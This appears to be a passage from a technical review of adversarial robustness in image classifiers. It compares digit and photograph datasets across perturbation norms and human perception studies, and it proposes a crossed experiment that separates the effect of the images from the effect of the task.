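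However, the separation between classes predicts robustness poorly across the four datasets. The classes in SVHN are less than half as far apart as those in CIFAR-10, yet the network trained on SVHN was about 11 points more robust at the same ε. SVHN also has the same ten labels as MNIST but far lower robust accuracy, despite a smaller ε. The images may explain this gap, although ε is a much larger fraction of the separation in SVHN than in MNIST.

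One weakness of this unit is that a single pair of images sets the smallest distance. Typical ℓ∞ distances don't help, because one very different pixel makes the distance large. Ding and colleagues found that these distances were almost always close to 1, and used ℓ2 distances instead. Even with ℓ2 distances matched between classes, sets of digits differed in robustness. Separation isn't a reliable guide for training either. According to *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the training budget that gave the best overall accuracy was about twice the separation-based value on two-dimensional artificial data, and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

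### Thresholding on MNIST and the choice of norm

A network can also make part of the budget useless to the attacker. Mądry and colleagues inspected their adversarially trained digit network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had a single nonzero weight, so instead of combining neighbouring pixels it computed

$$\max(0,\;\alpha x-\beta)$$

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. The output is zero for any x below β/α. A pixel darker than β/α − ε therefore still gives zero after the attack, and the rest of the network receives no trace of the perturbation. The three filters cut the picture off at different brightness levels, and the second layer used only their outputs.

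The network learned this thresholding defence during adversarial training, although nobody had specified it. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Their adversarially trained network therefore learned more than thresholding, but thresholding works unusually well on digits, where most pixels are far from any sensible threshold.

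Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested how much of this robustness remains under other norms, including ℓ0, which is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. They ran many attacks on several networks, with and without gradients, and counted a network as fooled on an image if any attack succeeded. They also built a classifier, ABS, which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image.

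| Classifier | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Standard training, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding alone raises accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 64%, but it does not help under ℓ2. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 allows a total squared change of 1.5² = 2.25, and moving a black pixel to the midpoint uses 0.5² = 0.25 of that, so the attacker can move nine black pixels to the midpoint. With ℓ0, the attacker can turn 12 black pixels white, and under that attack the adversarially trained network did worse than the standardly trained one.

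The ranking can also change with the budget within a single norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network beats ABS with rounding, but Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favour ABS, because the other network was trained only against perturbations up to 0.3. Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their digit network with PGD and reported good accuracy at ℓ2 budgets as large as 4.5. Schott and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients and fooled the same network on half the images with ℓ2 changes of 1.4 or less.

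The high robust accuracy of adversarially trained digit networks therefore comes partly from pairing near-binary pixels with a norm that limits each pixel separately. It is little evidence of how they would compare with photograph networks under another norm. With standard training, where networks don't learn to exploit this pairing, the advantage of digits does carry over to ℓ2. Schott and colleagues needed a change of 1.1 to bring their standard digit network down to 50% accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had only 4.49% accuracy at 0.25, even though a photograph has about four times as many values to spread the change over.

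### What people notice, and when they change their answer

The usual reason for keeping ε small is that people shouldn't notice the perturbation, which suggests measuring perturbations by how noticeable they are to people. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed at different strengths. People almost always missed changes of 1/255, spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, and spotted over 80% of those at 8/255.

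*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) reports a somewhat higher threshold. In its test, 36 people compared original and perturbed photographs side by side and rated the difference on a scale where 2 meant visible but not annoying and 3 meant annoying. The average rating was below 2 for ε up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and above 2.5 at 16 and 32.

The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is thus close to the limit of what people overlook, at least in photographs larger than those in CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times as large and plainly visible. A fair comparison in this unit would need detection thresholds for digits measured the same way, and neither study included digits. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that people are more sensitive to changes in MNIST pixels than in CIFAR-10 pixels.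 But it calculates perceived distance with a formula instead of testing viewers, and the distances it reports are smaller on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 (44.78 against 51.98 for its own attack), which doesn't fit that conclusion.

People can notice that an image has changed and still give it the same label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested 349 people on original and altered MNIST digits. They classified 90% correctly when the attack had altered up to about 14% of the pixels, and 71% when it had altered more. This threshold measures how many pixels changed, not how much each one changed, so it can't be converted into an ℓ∞ budget.

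In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured whether ℓ∞ perturbations change the label people give a digit. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the ℓ∞ budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

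| ℓ∞ budget | Relabelled, changed by program | Relabelled, changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At the standard MNIST budget of ε = 0.3, an attacker can turn roughly a fifth to a quarter of the digits into different digits, but robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore score no more than about 79%, well below the certified 93.32% of the best MNIST network in the 2020 tests. On the relabelled images, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never agreed with people, while a network with standard training agreed on 33%. So some of the measured robustness on MNIST comes from networks keeping the original label when the digit has changed.

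Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The usual budget of 8/255 is less than a third of either. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to classify the images that had fooled their network and found that a few photographs become ambiguous with smaller changes.

No simple distance will match human judgement on every image. Tramèr and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs in which an ℓ2 change of about 20 replaces the animal with a piece of fruit, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. They also prove that finding a distance that always agrees with people is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label, so one could classify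 any picture correctly by comparing it with one labelled example per class.

### Which comparisons survive

The first three rows below are candidate units for measuring perturbation size. The last row gives the ℓ∞ change that cuts the accuracy of a network with standard training to 50%. The MNIST value comes from Schott and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 value comes from Redgrave and Czajka, who found that AutoAttack left a standard network with 39% accuracy at 1/255.

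| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of pixel values | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Half the smallest distance between classes | 0.369 | 0.106 | 3.5 |
| Change at which people relabel images | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 2 to 4 |
| Change that halves a standard network's accuracy, roughly | 0.08 | under 0.004 | over 20 |

Class separation and human relabelling give similar ratios, although the first is based on distances between existing images and the second on how people label altered ones. Both ratios are far too small to explain a ratio of 20. With standard training, digit classifiers are more robust than photograph classifiers in all of these units. The same is true with adversarial training, at least under PGD, because the budgets used by Yang and colleagues, 0.1 for digits and 0.031 for photographs, are also about equal as shares of the change at which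 people relabel images.

The drop in robustness from MNIST to blended digits disappears after correcting for contrast. In the matched-distance control of Ding and colleagues, binarised digits remained about 7 points more robust than smoothed ones, which is better evidence that the images affect robustness. This difference is much smaller than the one between MNIST and the blended images, and it was measured only on digits.

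For blended images, the difference in robustness between digit and object recognition depends on the unit used to measure perturbations. The difference remains clear after correcting for contrast, but correcting for the distance between classes could remove it for some networks. If blending halves both class separations, digit classes remain 3.5 times as far apart as object classes, so this second correction could raise the object scores by a factor of up to 3.5. The fully connected network would still be clearly more robust on digits, at 0.150 against at most 0.080 on objects. ResNet50 could be almost equally robust on both, at 0.296 against at most 0.294, and LeNet could be more robust on objects, at 0.239 on digits against at most 0.303.

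Whether to divide the perturbation size by the separation between classes depends on what the comparison is for. The labels determine which images a network must tell apart, so if object classes are closer together than digit classes in the same pictures, that is one way the task makes the network vulnerable. Dividing by the separation would remove part of the effect that Kunhardt and colleagues wanted to measure. It makes more sense when comparing how far two networks fall short of the robustness their tasks allow.

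## An experiment that would separate images from task

Even with an agreed unit for perturbations, MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both images and task. Separating the two effects takes at least four measurements, one for each combination of two kinds of image and two tasks.

### Three effects and the measurements they need

Let R(i, t) be the robustness of a network trained on images of kind i to do task t, with the same network design, training and attack throughout. For two kinds of image, 1 and 2, and two tasks, a and b, there are three effects to estimate:

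$$\text{Images, with the task fixed:}\quad I(t)=R(1,t)-R(2,t)$$

$$\text{Task, with the images fixed:}\quad T(i)=R(i,a)-R(i,b)$$

$$\text{Interaction:}\quad J=T(1)-T(2)$$

The interaction is zero if changing the task changes R by the same amount on both kinds of image. Computing the interaction requires all four values of R.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 supply only two of them. The gap between the datasets can be split into an image effect and a task effect:

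$$R(\text{M},\text{digits})-R(\text{C},\text{objects})=\big[R(\text{M},\text{digits})-R(\text{C},\text{digits})\big]+\big[R(\text{C},\text{digits})-R(\text{C},\text{objects})\big]$$

But R(C, digits) can't be measured, because it is the robustness of a network that names the digit in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and those photographs have no digit labels. If we had the value, the images would account for the whole gap if it equalled the CIFAR-10 object score, and the task would if it equalled the MNIST score. Splitting the gap the other way requires object labels for MNIST digits, which don't exist either. Relabelling every 7 as "horse" wouldn't supply them, because renaming the classes leaves the task unchanged.

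Kunhardt and colleagues add a third kind of picture, blended images that have labels for both tasks. Three kinds of picture and two tasks make six combinations, of which the study measured four. These are enough to estimate the effect of task on the blends and one effect of image kind within each task. They aren't enough to estimate an interaction, because only the blends have both tasks. The design therefore could not test the claim that images and task also act jointly.

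Even with all four measurements, whether images and task interact can depend on the scale used. Suppose that editing the pictures raises robust accuracy from 20% to 40% on one task and from 40% to 80% on another. The edit helps the second task twice as much in percentage points, but it helps both equally as a ratio. An interaction holds on every scale only if the order reverses, for example if digit classifiers are more robust than object classifiers on one kind of picture and less robust on the other.

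### Signal and distraction in the blended images

The choice of scale also affects how much of the original gap seems to remain after blending. The table compares the R scores of digit and object networks at the end of training.

| Network | Digits ÷ objects, separate datasets | Digits ÷ objects, blends | Digits − objects, separate datasets | Digits − objects, blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
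| ResNet50 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected | 9.2 | 6.5 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Most of the gap remains for ResNet50 and the fully connected network when it is measured as a ratio, but less than half remains for any of the three models when it is measured as a difference.

By the definitions used so far, any difference in robustness that remains on the blends is a task effect, since P(x) is the same for both networks and only P(y|x) differs. But changing the task here changes both the kind of thing the network has to recognise and which half of the blend the label depends on. The photograph is a distraction for the digit network, as the digit is for the object network.

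If each network learned to ignore the distracting half completely, the digit network would in effect be an MNIST network working at half contrast, and the object network a CIFAR-10 network at half contrast. The blends would then repeat the original comparison, with the image statistics and the task still tied together. Digits might be more robust because they consist of bold strokes, whatever the task. Kunhardt and colleagues suggest that digits are harder to attack partly because shape defines them and they vary less than objects do, and this explanation concerns the images at least as much as the task.

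Other evidence shows that the features identifying the label affect the directions in which a network is vulnerable, even when the task stays the same. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the coarse patterns from MNIST, so that only fine detail could identify the digit. A ResNet-18 trained on these images still reached 98.71% clean accuracy. Changing its answer took larger coarse changes than for networks trained on ordinary MNIST, and it relied on fine detail that those networks hardly use.

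A cheap control could separate the effects of contrast and distraction. Instead of blending each digit with a photograph, one would blend it with a uniform grey image:

$$G=0.5M+0.25$$

The digit then has the same contrast as in a blend, but no photograph behind it. The drop in R from MNIST to G would measure the effect of contrast, and any further drop from G to the blends would measure the effect of the photograph. The same can be done with CIFAR-10 photographs. If the second drop were small for both tasks, the blends would add little to the original comparison.

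### Pictures for a crossed design

A better experiment needs pictures with at least two labels, neither of which helps predict the other. It also needs two versions of each picture that keep both labels. Several kinds of picture could meet these requirements, each with different weaknesses.

Blends at varied ratios are the smallest change to the existing study. With a share w of digit and 1 − w of photograph, the picture is

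$$F_w=wM+(1-w)C$$

The digit and the photograph have equal contrast at w ≈ 0.45, based on the standard deviations of pixel values given earlier. The smallest distances between classes are equal at w ≈ 0.22, where the digit is much fainter. The experiment is worth running at both values, because matching the distances may remove part of the task effect.

One could also lower w until digit and object networks are equally robust. The ratio (1 − w)/w at that point measures how much more contrast the photograph needs than the digit. A ratio near 3.5 would suggest that the distance between classes explains the digits' advantage, whereas a much higher ratio would mean that something else contributes.

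In these blends, strengthening the digit always weakens the photograph. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) avoids this by giving separate weights to the shape image and the texture image it combines. The study examines robustness to image corruptions, not adversarial attacks, but its method would let researchers vary the distraction while keeping the signal constant.

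Each image could show a photographed house number from SVHN next to a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph, which would keep the signal and the distraction in separate pixels. Both halves would be photographs with ten possible classes. One network would classify the digit and another the object. A second version of each image would have both halves saturated, as Ding and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, giving four combinations of images and task.

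This layout also lets researchers confine the attack to one half. If changes to the distracting half alone can fool a network, the network hasn't learned to ignore that half. Restricting the attack during training can also change which half the network uses. On the joined digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues, adversarial training didn't stop networks from relying on the digits. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reports that adversarial training does stop this if the training attack can change only the digit half, and by enough to make the digit unreliable. The training attack therefore has to treat both halves alike, because otherwise it can itself affect which half the network uses.

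However, house numbers and objects still look different. Drawn shapes avoid this problem because the same image can have several labels. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) uses four datasets in which every combination of the labelled properties occurs. One of them, dSprites, consists of black-and-white drawings labelled by shape, size, orientation and position. Another, MPI3D, contains photographs of real objects on a robotic finger, with labels that include shape, size and position. Training networks to classify either shape or size in each of these two datasets would cover all four combinations of images and task, although the two datasets contain different shapes.

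Another advantage is that the drawings are black and white. Any two different drawings therefore differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes is 1 for every task. As with binarised digits, rounding the pixels undoes any attack with a budget below 0.5, so a classifier can be as accurate under attack as without one, whichever property it classifies. If networks were still less robust on size than on shape, the cause would have to be the classifiers that training produces, since the geometry of the classes under this norm couldn't explain the difference.

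### Keeping everything else equal

Both tasks should have the same number of equally common classes, so that random guessing is equally accurate on both. Researchers can group sizes or positions into as many classes as there are shapes. Both tasks should also have the same number of training images, because robustness seems to need more examples than clean accuracy does.

Each combination needs both standard and adversarial training. The experiment should use AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular network and its defence. Both attacks should cover a range of budgets at which every combination's accuracy is above zero but below its clean accuracy. For networks with standard training, these budgets must be much smaller than 0.3, because object networks fail well below that.

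Three network designs, two kinds of training and four combinations of images and task make 24 conditions. Twenty runs of each would take 480 networks, twice as many as Kunhardt and colleagues trained from scratch, and adversarial training is several times slower than ordinary training. Fewer runs would probably be enough, since the scores at the end of training differed much less between runs than between digits and objects. The time saved would be better used to repeat the experiment with other collections of pictures, which the original study couldn't do.

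### What each view predicts

The four views of the gap imply different results for the side-by-side pictures. The table gives the robust accuracy expected under three of these views after adversarial training at a budget of 8/255.

| Pictures | Network names | If the images decide | If the task decides | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | digit | low | high | intermediate |
| Original | object | low | low | lowest |
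| Saturated | digit | high | high | highest |
| Saturated | object | high | low | intermediate |

The view that both matter doesn't predict which of the two intermediate values is higher or whether the effects interact. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because any two nonzero effects would support it. The sizes of the effects would therefore be more informative than whether they are statistically significant.

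If training is the main cause, all four combinations should fall well short of the best possible robustness, and better training should bring them closer together. Testing this requires several levels of training, for example with more images or larger networks, on pictures whose best possible robustness is known. The black-and-white drawings would work, since rounding already shows what a classifier can achieve on them. If the four combinations stayed in the same order at every level of training, training alone wouldn't explain the differences between them.

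The drawings can also be used to test whether it matters which pixels determine the label. If digits have an advantage on the blends because of their bold strokes, that advantage should mostly disappear on the drawings, where the labels depend on the same pixels. If the advantage comes from the kind of recognition the task requires, naming a shape and naming a size could still differ in robustness on the drawings.

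Published results give rough values for three of the four side-by-side combinations, though from separate collections. Yang and colleagues measured 54.2% on house numbers, about 11 points above their CIFAR-10 figure, while saturation added 36 points to object recognition in tests by Ding and colleagues. The larger effect of saturation suggests that the images matter more than the task, but the house numbers and objects are also different pictures, and much of the effect of saturation may come from rounding. The fourth combination, saturated house numbers, would reach about 90% if the two effects added up.

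### Several labels on the same faces

Face datasets already have many labels per picture. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) used CelebA, which labels more than 200,000 pictures for 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a separate network of the same design for each attribute, then attacked all 40 networks on the same 1,000 pictures. They counted a change as adversarial only if the picture's measured visual similarity to the original stayed above a threshold.

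Attacks changed the answer on most pictures for the attributes Big Nose and Young, but on none for Wavy Hair and Wearing Necklace. Since the images were the same for every attribute, this looks at first like a very large effect of the task.

But much of it may come from the attacks and the training. Even with no limit on visual similarity, the strongest attack changed only 65.7% of the correct answers. An attacker who may change a picture in any way can replace it with one that has the opposite label, so the attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. When one network learned all 40 attributes together, the same method succeeded on almost all of them, which suggests that Wavy Hair isn't inherently hard to attack. Changing the loss used to train the separate networks raised the success rate within the similarity limit from 59.7% to 78.4%, with the same pictures and labels.

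The attributes also differ in how common they are. Always giving the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time on average, and an attack can find it hard to change the predictions of a network that strongly favours that answer. *FairFace* (2019), a more balanced collection of faces labelled for race, gender and age, might be a better starting point, but it doesn't include adversarial tests.

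Most perturbations made for one attribute had no effect on the networks for other attributes. The exceptions mainly involved related attributes. For example, 26% of the perturbations that changed the answer for Goatee also changed it for No Beard. By comparison, more than 30% of the perturbations made for a partly trained network still worked on the same network after further training. Different tasks therefore seem to make networks vulnerable in different directions on the same images, though this doesn't show that one task is more robust than another.

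*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) provides a comparison under a stronger attack. Its defence adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the adversarial perturbation before classification. The attack accounts for this process and averages over its randomness. On high-quality CelebA faces, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was 90.6% for detecting eyeglasses and 59.1% for detecting a smile. With a different generative model as the defence, the figures were 75.0% and 40.4%.

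A gap of more than 30 points with both defences is fairly strong evidence that the choice of label matters. But this gap has the same weakness as the gap on the blends, because glasses and smiles occupy different pixels and glasses have sharper edges. Glasses are also much rarer than smiles, so a classifier that usually predicts "no glasses" would look robust. The defence may also contribute to the gap, since removing noise can remove faint details such as a slight smile. Clean accuracy also differed between the two tasks.

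Other studies of faces fit the design less well. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) trained networks to predict either ethnicity or age from the same faces, but the tasks had different numbers of classes (five for ethnicity, nine for age). More usefully, it found that adding a training penalty for unequal losses between groups left pictures closer to the decision boundary on both tasks, although the images and labels were unchanged. The networks' errors under attack rose by up to 9%.

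In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) estimated how far images lie from a network's decision boundary. The median distance was 0.38 on Adience and 0.12 on UTKFace, two face datasets used for predicting age. Because the task is roughly the same, the images seem to explain the difference, although the age groups and image sizes may differ too. On CIFAR-100, the distance fell from 0.10 to 0.06 when coarse labels replaced fine ones, which fits Li and colleagues' argument that networks trained on coarse labels learn less robust features.

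Beyond faces, Mao and colleagues studied up to 11 tasks on the same indoor scenes, and they suggest that some tasks are inherently harder to attack. But each task has its own measure of error. On their street scenes, 100 steps of PGD cut the segmentation score to about a fifth of its clean value and multiplied the depth error by six, and we can't tell from these two changes which task is more robust.

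### Shape and texture in one picture

The closest existing match to the crossed design comes from research on which image features networks use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in single images. For a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings.

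Such a picture has two correct labels, one for its shape and one for its texture. Both come from the same 16 classes, unlike the labels for the blended digits and objects, so the two tasks differ only in which features determine the label.

Adversarial training also changes which features a network relies on. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) tested standard and adversarially trained networks on these pictures. Adversarial training cut reliance on texture by a factor of about 2.7, and the networks went from classifying mostly by texture to mostly by shape. One possible explanation is that shape is harder for an attacker to change within a small budget. But the networks could use either cue, so the test doesn't measure how robust each cue would be on its own.

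An experiment could measure that by training one network to name the shape and another to name the texture, then attacking both at the same budgets. The existing set has only 1,200 pictures, far too few for training, but the procedure that made them can produce more. If one network were much more robust than the other, that would mean robustness can depend heavily on which features carry the label, even when the possible answers are the same. The digits' advantage on the blends would then be much weaker evidence about digit recognition itself.
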